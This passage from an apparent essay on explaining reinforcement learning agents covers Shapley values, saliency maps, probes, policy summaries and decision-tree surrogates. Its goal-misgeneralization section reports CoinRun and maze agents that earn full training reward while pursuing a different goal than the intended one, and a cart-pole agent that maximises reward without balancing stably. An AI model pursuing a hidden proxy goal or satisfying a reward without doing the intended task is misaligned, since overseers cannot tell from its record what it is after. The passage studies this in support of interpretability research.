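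These figures also assume that, if the arrow were missing from the sign, the car could work out the turn from the distance alone, since each distance appears at only one junction. If the car instead follows only the arrow and turns at random without it, the direction gets all the credit, 0.5 for the behaviour at each junction and 5 for the return at the second. A trained policy does not include a rule for missing information, so whoever explains it has to supply one.

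The calculation also soon becomes impractical, because every extra feature doubles the number of combinations to check. Beechey and colleagues treat 4 × 4 Minesweeper, which has 16 features and therefore 65,536 combinations, as close to the limit for exact results. For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. They prove that an ideal network would give the exact values, but a user would have to trust that the trained network's estimates are close to them.

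Unlike the probabilities, accurate Shapley values for behaviour and outcomes show the user which facts influenced the choice and which of them affected the return. But they do not show where the road not chosen would lead. For example, the passenger could learn that the arrow at the second junction was worth 2.5 points without learning that a right turn leaves the map.

### What is the agent after?

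A user may care less about any one choice than about the goal behind all of them. Reading the reward that the developers wrote is not enough to identify that goal, because an agent can earn a high reward throughout training and still have learned to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

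The trained agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour in every training level, so a user could not have told from the agent's record or the published reward which one it had learned. Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but acts as if it were maximising a different reward.

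"Goal" here is a description of behaviour, and several descriptions may fit. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it completely would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests that a similar small advantage in its own agent may have come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, rather than from any attraction to the coin.

The problem occurs in several games. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

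Developers can reduce the ambiguity if they know about it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in new levels. In the follow-up study, the agent continued to learn in levels with displaced coins but received no reward information there, and the researchers report that it learned to go for the coin. The people who devised these remedies already suspected that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level, whereas in a hospital or a traffic network, nobody may have thought of the confusion that matters.

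Langosco and colleagues also tested whether they could use the critic to find out what the agent had learned. They compared its values for 950 images from different parts of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This matches the agent's behaviour, so the critic's values might appear to be a good indication of the agent's goal.

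A further test showed that the actor and critic had learned different goals. The researchers let the character run through the end wall. The critic's value was highest just before the wall and fell once the character had passed it. Someone who relied on the critic to identify the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or turn back, but it kept running to the right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

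## What can be read from the agent's neural network

A Q-value or an action probability is the last number in a long calculation. The reasons it leaves out might still be earlier in the network, but premise 4 is that a user cannot read them there. Anyone with a copy of the network can print its weights and its **activations**, the intermediate results that its units each calculate from a particular input.

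### Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

Suppose a new version of the heating agent reads the electricity price as well as the room temperature, and its network has two units in the middle. If c is the number of degrees below 20 °C and e is the price on a scale from 0 to 5, training might produce these units:

u₁ = c + e

u₂ = c − e

At 17 °C and a price of 1, the units output 4 and 2. At 18 °C and a price of 2, they output 4 and 0. An engineer who looked only at u₁ would see a 4 both times, even though the temperature and the price had changed. The network still encodes the temperature, because half the sum of the two outputs is c, which is 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. Researchers call this a **distributed representation** because the network encodes a feature of the input across several units that also encode other features.

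Training does not make the network easier to read. Suppose the network has to add 0.2 to the value of medium for every degree below 20 °C. It can calculate 0.1u₁ + 0.1u₂, whereas a more readable network, with one unit for c alone, would calculate 0.2c. Both add 0.6 at 17 °C, and Q-learning corrects only errors in the output, so it does not favour the readable version. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) regards this as a fundamental limitation of post-hoc methods, which look for information in networks not designed to provide it.

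The position of a weight is arbitrary too. If an engineer swapped two units along with all their connections, the weights would move but the output would stay the same. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Two networks can therefore behave identically even if no weight in one equals the weight in the same position in the other.

The engineer could recover c because she had the formulas for u₁ and u₂. In a trained network, she would have to discover which features exist and which combinations of units represent them.

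### What a saliency map shows

A **saliency map** avoids this problem by showing which parts of the input most affect the output, usually as bright patches on an image. There are two main ways to calculate one.

A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, uses calculus to find how much the output would change if any one pixel became very slightly brighter. It is quick to compute and has an exact meaning, but it can be hard to interpret. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) explains that the changes that affect the output most may produce images that could never occur in the game.

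Greydanus and colleagues used a perturbation map instead. They ran the network on a game image and recorded its raw score for each action, before softmax turned the scores into probabilities. Then they blurred a small patch and ran the network again. They chose a blur because covering the patch with a grey square would add edges, and the network might react to those. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores:

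S = ½ Σ [ original score − score after blurring ]²

Suppose the scores for three actions are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the patch around the ball changes them to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5. The saliency of that patch is ½ × (0.8² + 0.6² + 0²) = 0.5. Repeating this every five pixels across an 80 × 80 image takes 256 blurred copies and gives a map of saliency. A second map, calculated the same way from the critic's value, shows which patches affect its forecast of future reward.

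To check their saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents to copy an expert player and showed them the expert's move in a few "hint" pixels at the top of the screen. Other agents got random hints. All of the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed the difference.

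The maps also helped to find a fault in the reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts chasing them, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught.

A map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the agent does with them. Squaring the changes removes their sign, so a patch that makes "left" more attractive looks the same as one that makes it less attractive. A patch can also be bright without affecting the choice. If blurring it raised all three scores by 1, its saliency would be 1.5, but the action probabilities would not change. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a similar ambiguity in value-based agents. Each Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is, so a bright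 patch may matter for either.

Dark patches are also ambiguous. One agent beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple tennis game, more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the agent's paddle was bright and almost everything else was dark, including the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. They may be right, but the agent could have been using the ball's position in earlier images, because it had a recurrent network and their method blurs only the latest image.

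### Testing the stories behind the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers in 11 papers had based 46 claims about agents on saliency maps. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

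Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game rather than blurring pixels. They used Toybox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can move any object, so every image showed a position that the game could display. The agents played Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. If an agent had learned to recognise a gap in the wall, for example, the gap should stay bright wherever it was.

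| Explanation | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aims the ball at a gap in the bricks | Move the bricks sideways, then move the ball and paddle too | The gap became brighter or fainter depending on its position |
| The agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Fix the score, reset it, randomise it or count it down | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, but the score stayed about as bright |
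| The agent looks out for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | Brightness had almost no connection with distance |

The test with the score shows how little a map can reveal about behaviour. The score affected how the agent played, and the map correctly marked it. But the score was about as bright on the map when the agent coped well with a false score as when it died early. Across the different changes to the score, the correlation between the loss of reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27.

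As the map indicated, the gap in the bricks did affect the network's output in the original image. The mistake was to generalize this into a rule such as "the agent aims at gaps". Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them. They tested one kind of agent on two games, so their results do not show how often such explanations fail. But checking an explanation required a game that the researchers could rearrange, and a patient or a tenant has no similar way to check one.

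### A goal inside a maze agent

Research on the activations inside the network poses a more serious challenge to premise 4. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A simple formula based on three distances correctly predicted its choice in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

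The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it produces 128 **channels**, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 in which a patch of high activation moved with the cheese.

To test whether the agent used these channels, researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

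Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is much better evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a new behaviour and then produced it.

The explanation was incomplete, though. Editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695, on a scale where a higher number means that the agent heads more reliably for the chosen square. Moving the real cheese scored higher than either, so other parts of the network must also track it. The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, so the vector does not act as a simple signal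 that attracts the agent more as it gets stronger.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player cannot pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Two groups of researchers studied agents that learned the game by reinforcement learning without a model of it. These agents use a recurrent network called a DRC, which repeats its calculation several times before each move.

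In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network contained predictions of the agent's later moves. For example, they looked for a prediction, for each square, of which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. They used a **linear probe**, which is a weighted sum of activations, like the half-sum that recovered the temperature from u₁ and u₂. Unlike in that example, they did not know the weights, so they fitted them by comparing the activations with what the agent went on to do.

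The probe took 32 activations for each square as input and had five possible outputs (up, down, left, right and never), so it needed only 160 weights. The small size matters because a larger probe might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the agent's solution. Probes that were given the board but not the activations did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed the answers.

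When Bush and colleagues drew these answers as arrows on the board, most of the arrows formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The arrows became more accurate if the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as expected if the network used the time to improve a plan.

They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the right direction to the activations at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed.

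| Route that the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |

Adding random numbers of a similar size worked in at most about a third of cases. Each row of the table covers 200 levels, which the researchers made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade ones.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar agent and found that they could read its plans without a probe. They inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. In 59, activations marked parts of the path that a box or the agent would take. In many of these, a high activation on a square meant a move in one particular direction from there. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same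 to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. They could not find a meaning for 21 of the channels.

They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a route:

1. Some weights respond to the image of a box or a target and mark the squares beside it.
2. Other weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
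4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher activations suppresses the other.

Even here, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret every weight separately. The network's first two layers are linear, so their units could be mixed in countless ways without changing the result, as long as the next layer undid the mixing. The researchers therefore multiplied the weights of these layers with the next set of weights and interpreted the product.

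This is surprising because the agent was trained only to output moves and values, yet its network has learned part of a model of its environment, including which square each move leads to. A person who could see these activations would know what the agent expected to happen and, for a moment, which alternative it rejected, both of which are reasons under Premise 1.

Explaining a choice also requires knowing what the outcomes are worth, which is harder to find. Every move in Sokoban loses the agent 0.1 points, so a shorter route scores higher. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations along a route do not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route tends to connect the box to the target first. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. If a user asked why the agent took the shorter route, "because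 moves lose points" would explain why training produced the mechanism, but the plan itself contains no comparison of points lost.

### Concepts that people did not already have

The researchers knew what to look for in the maze and in Sokoban, but an agent that plays better than any person may rely on features that nobody has named. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched for such features in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses its network to guide a search through possible moves, so premise 2 does not cover it, but its network is just as hard to read.

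The search gave the researchers pairs of examples: a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, and a worse one that it rejected. They looked for a set of weights v that gave the preferred line a higher weighted sum of activations, z, at every step t:

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

They also kept as many of the weights as possible at zero, so that each v would pick out one idea. This nearly answers a contrastive question, because v stands for something that the preferred line has more of. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. In both cases, nobody yet knows what v stands for.

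Schut and colleagues checked the method on familiar chess ideas. They report that strengthening an idea's vector inside the network made AlphaZero's moves fit that idea better.

Most of the unfamiliar vectors could not be taught to an earlier version of the network. The researchers trained that version on example positions for each vector, then tested whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors. A check for ideas already present in human games removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 vectors would pass both.

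Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

This is encouraging, since it suggests that people can learn some of a network's reasons even when they have no words for them. But the grandmasters had to work out each idea from the examples, without an explanation in words, and the researchers chose them partly because few other people could do this.

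### Larger networks

The methods have also worked, to some extent, on much larger networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) studied two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. These models learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence that the methods can work on larger networks, but not evidence about the agents in premise 2.

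Both started out as models of images and language, so their units are easier to label. Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers to the calculation, and researchers can work out which words that list makes more likely. Häon and colleagues chose groups of units associated with words for "fast" and "slow" and held their activations constant. In ten simulated tasks, the arm moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" units held constant than with the "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from negligible to large.

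An agent trained only by reinforcement learning on room temperatures or game images learns no words that could describe its units, so someone has to propose a meaning for each unit or combination of units and then test it.

That work is still mostly limited to small problems. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), which applies such methods to language-model agents, notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. It also cites Orgad and colleagues' argument that few findings have led to concrete performance improvements. Taufeeque and colleagues' work is a partial exception. They strengthened the weights that extend a route, which enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

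Automation could reduce the labour. Taufeeque and colleagues used a simple program to label the channels of four more Sokoban networks, and found the same kinds of channels. AI systems might eventually do more of the research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of findings about planning in reinforcement learning agents, such as whether a probe can recover an agent's later moves.

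### Opening a box and inspecting one

These studies show that premise 4 is not true of everyone. Researchers have read plans and goals from networks that learned only to choose actions, and have confirmed what they read by changing the agent's behaviour. But they had copies of the weights and could run the agent thousands of times in its environment. In the maze and in Sokoban, the channels lined up with the squares of a board, so the researchers could easily see what an activation referred to.

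A hospital's treatment agent has no such board. A researcher who suspects that its network predicts the patient's blood pressure next week could train a probe to look for that prediction. To test whether the agent uses it, she would have to change the activations and see which treatments the agent chose. She could do this safely on stored records, but they would not show how those treatments would have affected the patients. A nurse or patient could not do any of this during an appointment.

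But users would not have to repeat the research. Anyone who knows the rules of Sokoban can follow the arrows that Bush and colleagues drew. If developers supplied a display like this with an agent, users could see the planned route without knowing what a weight is. Premise 4 would then be false of that agent for the question "What will happen next?"

Users would still have to trust the display. Bush and colleagues' arrows sometimes had gaps, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes had partly relied on channels that correlated with the plan but did not cause the moves. A user could not tell such an error from a flaw in the agent's plan. Developers would have to recheck the display whenever they retrained the agent, because the same feature might end up in different units.

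Premise 4 is therefore true of a user who has only the network, but it may stop being true once the agent's developers have done this work. How soon that happens will depend on the agent. The Sokoban display took the work of two research groups, for a game with four boxes, and it still would not show the user the penalty for a move.

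## Why a sequence of decisions is harder to inspect than a single one

Suppose a user could get a good explanation of every single choice an agent makes. According to premise 5, the user still would not know what course of behaviour those choices add up to. The heating agent shows why, even though its table gives its choice at every temperature: high below 14 °C, medium from 14 to 18 °C, low from 18 to 20 °C, and off above 20 °C. Suppose the room is at 19 °C at the start of a five-hour evening, and each half hour of heating uses one unit of energy on low and two on medium. What the agent does then depends on the house:

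| House | Effect of the settings | Choices over the evening | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well insulated | Low warms the room to 21 °C, off lets it fall back to 19 °C | Low, off, low, off … | 5 |
| Average | Low keeps the room at 19 °C | Low, low, low, low … | 10 |
| Draughty | Low lets the room fall to 17 °C, medium warms it back to 19 °C | Low, medium, low, medium … | 15 |

The policy is the same in all three houses, but it uses three times as much energy in the draughty house as in the well-insulated one. The tenant cannot learn this from the table, because the table does not describe the house.

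### Why single choices do not add up

An agent's action helps determine its next state, and so which choices it will face later, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one message does not change the next message. To judge one of the agent's choices, a user therefore has to know about the choices that follow it.

The consequences of a decision may also appear late. In Sokoban, a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, yet the run may continue for another fifty moves, each the best available. A log shows when the run failed but doesn't identify the push that made the puzzle unsolvable.

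The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of actions, and a person who checked one per second would need about 35,000 years. A greedy policy removes most of these because it takes only one action in each state. If the environment involves no chance, the policy produces one run from each starting point. But if every action can turn out in two ways, the same policy can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, different 20-step runs from one starting point. Many of those runs may pass through the same states, which makes learning feasible, but a user who wants to know how a run can go wrong still has to consider the order of events.

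Memory also makes decisions harder to inspect. If the delivery robot uses a recurrent network, it may turn left in one corridor and right in another that looks identical, because its choice can depend on earlier images. If it enters each corridor equally often, a rule that uses only the current image can match at most half of its turns there.

### Explaining one choice or the whole policy

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) distinguishes **local** explanations, which explain why an agent chose an action in a given state, from **global** explanations, which describe its policy more generally. Saliency maps are local. A belief map is also local because it starts from one state and one action, even though it covers future states.

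The simplest global explanation is to let the user watch the agent. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that this can waste a great deal of time, for example if a self-driving car spends an hour stuck in traffic. Viewers may also stop paying attention before anything important happens. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, selects short clips instead. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

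I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

In tests, the program ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps each, built around the most important states. The clips include the steps before and after each important state because a single moment, such as one second of a self-driving car's journey, would tell a viewer very little. The most important states often resemble each other, so a second version of the program compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

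The choice of formula affects what the user sees. Amitai and Amir use a variant that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. The heating agent's table gives these results:

| Room temperature | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14 °C | **2.9** | 0.4 |
| 14–16 °C | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 16–18 °C | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 18–20 °C | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Above 20 °C | 2.5 | **0.8** |

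A one-clip summary would show a cold room under the original formula and a warm room under the variant. Neither clip would show the room at 19 °C, the temperature it stays at all evening in the average house.

Both formulas also rely on the agent's own estimates. If an agent wrongly gives all its actions similar values in a dangerous state, the program will treat that state as unimportant and leave it out of the summary. Such a summary is therefore a poor way to find the failures a user most needs to know about, which are those the agent's values do not reflect.

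A few clips can also give a false impression. Amitai and Amir compared agents that played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. One clip showed the best agent hopping between logs, and some viewers concluded that it was indecisive. In a driving simulation, the developers had rewarded one agent for keeping its distance from other cars and another for using the bottom lane. Every clip of the first agent happened to show it in the bottom lane, so it looked like the second.

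Agents may also look alike in the clips because they agree in the most important states, even if they behave differently everywhere else. Amitai and Amir therefore run two agents together and look for states in which the agents choose different actions. At each one, the program lets the second agent follow its own choices for a few steps, then compares the states the two agents reach. The comparison is needed because some disagreements have no lasting effect. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right before both continue in the same lane. This method answers a contrastive question about a course of behaviour, but only if the user has a second agent that behaves in the way they have in mind.

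### Explaining several steps together

Another approach explains a whole run with a mathematical guarantee. A formal explanation of one choice is a set of inputs such that, if they keep their values, the agent takes the same action whatever the other inputs are. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extend this to a sequence by looking for inputs at each step that together guarantee every action in the run.

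The obvious way to explain a sequence of decisions is to explain each step separately and join the results. The joined explanation is correct but usually long. Suppose an agent walks towards a stationary target, and each of its ten choices depends only on the target's row. The joined explanation lists the row ten times, although once would be enough because the row stays the same throughout the run.

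Bassan and colleagues compared two ways of explaining the runs of agents that crossed a grid in up to 14 steps, with 8 inputs per step. Joining the shortest explanations of the single steps gave an average of 35 inputs, while the best method for finding the shortest explanation of the whole run gave an average of 7. So even correct explanations of every step can obscure how few inputs are needed to explain the whole run.

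The shorter explanations take much more computation. A direct method copies the network once per step and analyses the copies as one large network. With a time limit of three hours per step, it found the shortest explanation in 29.8% of cases. The best method starts from inputs that could change an action and traces them back through earlier steps. It finished 99.7% of cases, in an average of 39 seconds, but the computation it needs can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. It also requires an exact description of how the environment changes. The explanations show which inputs were enough to produce the actions, but not what the actions were meant to achieve.

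### Extracting a tree from an agent

Instead of explaining a complicated policy, developers can train a simpler one to imitate it. This is a **surrogate policy**, and its **fidelity** is how often it chooses the same action as the agent. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which extracts a decision tree in four steps:

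1. Run the agent and record each state it visits, along with its action.
2. Train a tree to predict the action from the state.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the agent would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new tree, and repeat. Keep the best tree.

Step 3 is there because a tree makes mistakes that the agent does not. If the agent always drives in the middle of the lane, its own runs contain no examples of how to return from the edge, so a tree that drifts towards the edge has nothing to copy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that copying only the agent's own runs worked less well than a method that included this step, both on simple control problems and on simulated robots.

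VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action could lose a lot of reward. It samples each state for training in proportion to the gap between the state's best and worst Q-values, the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses. If the heating agent visited every temperature equally often, examples from below 14 °C would appear about twice as often as examples from 18–20 °C. For policy-based agents without Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities instead, which assumes that the policy has the form of a maximum-entropy policy.

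The trees earned nearly the same returns as the networks, but they varied enormously in size:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

In Atari Pong, a tree of 127 nodes earned 20 points, and a tree of 769 nodes earned 21. Without the extra weight on serious mistakes, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to earn 21. VIPER's trees may still be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which optimises trees directly instead of training them by imitation, reports that VIPER does not achieve the best balance between size and performance.

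A user could list the tests the decision tree used to choose one of the half-cheetah's actions, but could not keep its almost ten thousand nodes in mind to understand how the robot runs. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes deep VIPER trees as explainable but not interpretable, because a person cannot carry out their calculations unaided.

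### Why high fidelity can produce a different run

Bastani and colleagues prove that a surrogate can match almost all of an agent's choices and still earn nothing. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor that extends 99 steps in each direction. A side door 98 steps to the left leads to a prize of 300, and the right-hand end has a prize of 299.5. The agent walks left and goes through the door. Two very simple surrogates give these results on their own runs:

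| Surrogate | Choices that match the agent's | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 99 of 100 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 |

The surrogate that always goes left makes one mistake, when it walks past the door. A user who judged it by its 99% fidelity would expect it to collect the prize. The surrogate that always goes right earns almost as much as the agent, but a user who used it to explain the agent would be wrong about where the agent goes.

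Errors can also accumulate over a long run. In cart-pole, the agent earns one point for each of 200 steps. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the agent at random in 1% of steps, and every disagreement makes the pole fall. The surrogate then has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of completing the run, and its average return is about 86.

In practice, many disagreements between a surrogate and its agent are harmless. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) extracted linear policies as surrogates, which score each action by a weighted sum of the inputs. In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb out of a valley, small errors had little effect and simple imitation was enough. In a pendulum task, small errors quickly led to failure. There, the surrogates did better on average, and more consistently, when training also used the agent's advantages to show which choices affected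 the return.

Fidelity can also be high because the agent's behaviour is trivial. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a preprint on surrogates for agents that play from images, describes a Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action in every recorded state. A surrogate that always took this action would have 100% fidelity on those states, but a user could not learn from it how the agent might react to a ghost.

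A surrogate meant to replace the agent only needs to earn a high return, but one meant to explain the agent must also make the same choices in the states that matter, throughout the run.

### Is a short policy still opaque?

Small policies provide the best test of premise 5, since a user can read them in full. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for Mountain Car. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. With x for the car's position and v for its velocity, the three scores are:

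Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

No push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, the scores are:

| Velocity | Push left | No push | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 (moving left) | **0.71** | −0.98 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | **0.44** |
| +0.02 (moving right) | −0.53 | −0.08 | **0.60** |

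At these speeds, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already going. Someone who knows about the valley can work out that the car will swing higher and higher. As with the heating table, this would be impossible to work out from the numbers without their labels.

Even a user who knows the environment can miss a fault in a policy. VIPER's tree for simplified Pong had only 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test runs. Bastani and colleagues then used an automated solver to check every possible starting position within set limits, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. After they added one test at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the tree would never lose. The original network did not make this mistake, so a user who treated the tree as an explanation of the network would have blamed the network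 for a fault that only the tree had.

A good return can also hide how a run develops, as the cart-pole task shows. Bastani and colleagues trained an agent to balance the pole and extracted a decision tree from the agent. Neither the agent nor the tree was stable, meaning the cart and pole would not reliably settle at the target position. Both still earned the maximum return because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height.

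The trading agent that Dispoto and colleagues studied is a more encouraging case. Its linear surrogate bought when the volume of the best offers to buy was larger than the volume of the best offers to sell, and bet on a fall in price when it was smaller. A trader could understand this rule immediately, even though a standard measure had suggested that most of the agent's inputs were important. Dispoto and colleagues considered the surrogate's profits satisfactory compared with the agent's.

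However, this task hardly tests premise 5. Trades cost nothing and the reward depended only on the next change in price, so each decision was almost independent of the others and the agent gained little or nothing from looking further ahead. With a fee for every trade, a good policy would also depend on whether changing a position was worth the fee, and the rule might no longer work.

Premise 5 is therefore true of a user who sees only single choices. It can also be true of someone who has read the whole policy but does not know how the environment responds. With a good model of the environment, a user can work out by hand or simulate how a short policy will behave over time, and for some small systems a solver can prove what will happen. Even then, the user may not know why that behaviour was worth choosing, because neither the policy nor the model includes the reward.

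### Building readable policies from the start

If a tree performs as well as the network it imitates, developers can discard the network and use the tree as the agent. The tree's fidelity to the network then no longer matters, because the user is reading the policy that acts. Bastani and colleagues built their trees for this purpose. Using a tree also makes checking easier. For their Atari Pong tree, measuring how much the inputs would have to change to alter its action took under 3 seconds per state. The same check on a comparable network took between 12 and 649 seconds in four states and timed out after an hour in the fifth.

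A policy can also be written as a short program instead of a tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) first train a network, then search for a program that behaves similarly. In a car-racing simulator, their programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transfer more easily to new environments.

Readable policies do not always perform worse. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. But they object that nobody has shown such trees to be readable, since each test may combine several inputs in a weighted sum.

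To compare different kinds of policy, Kohler and colleagues extracted about 40,000 of them and rewrote them as plain Python programs, with every calculation spelled out. They used the time each program took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Neither measure came from people reading the programs. Trees took less time than networks, but small networks could take up fewer bytes. The best compromise between readability and return was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

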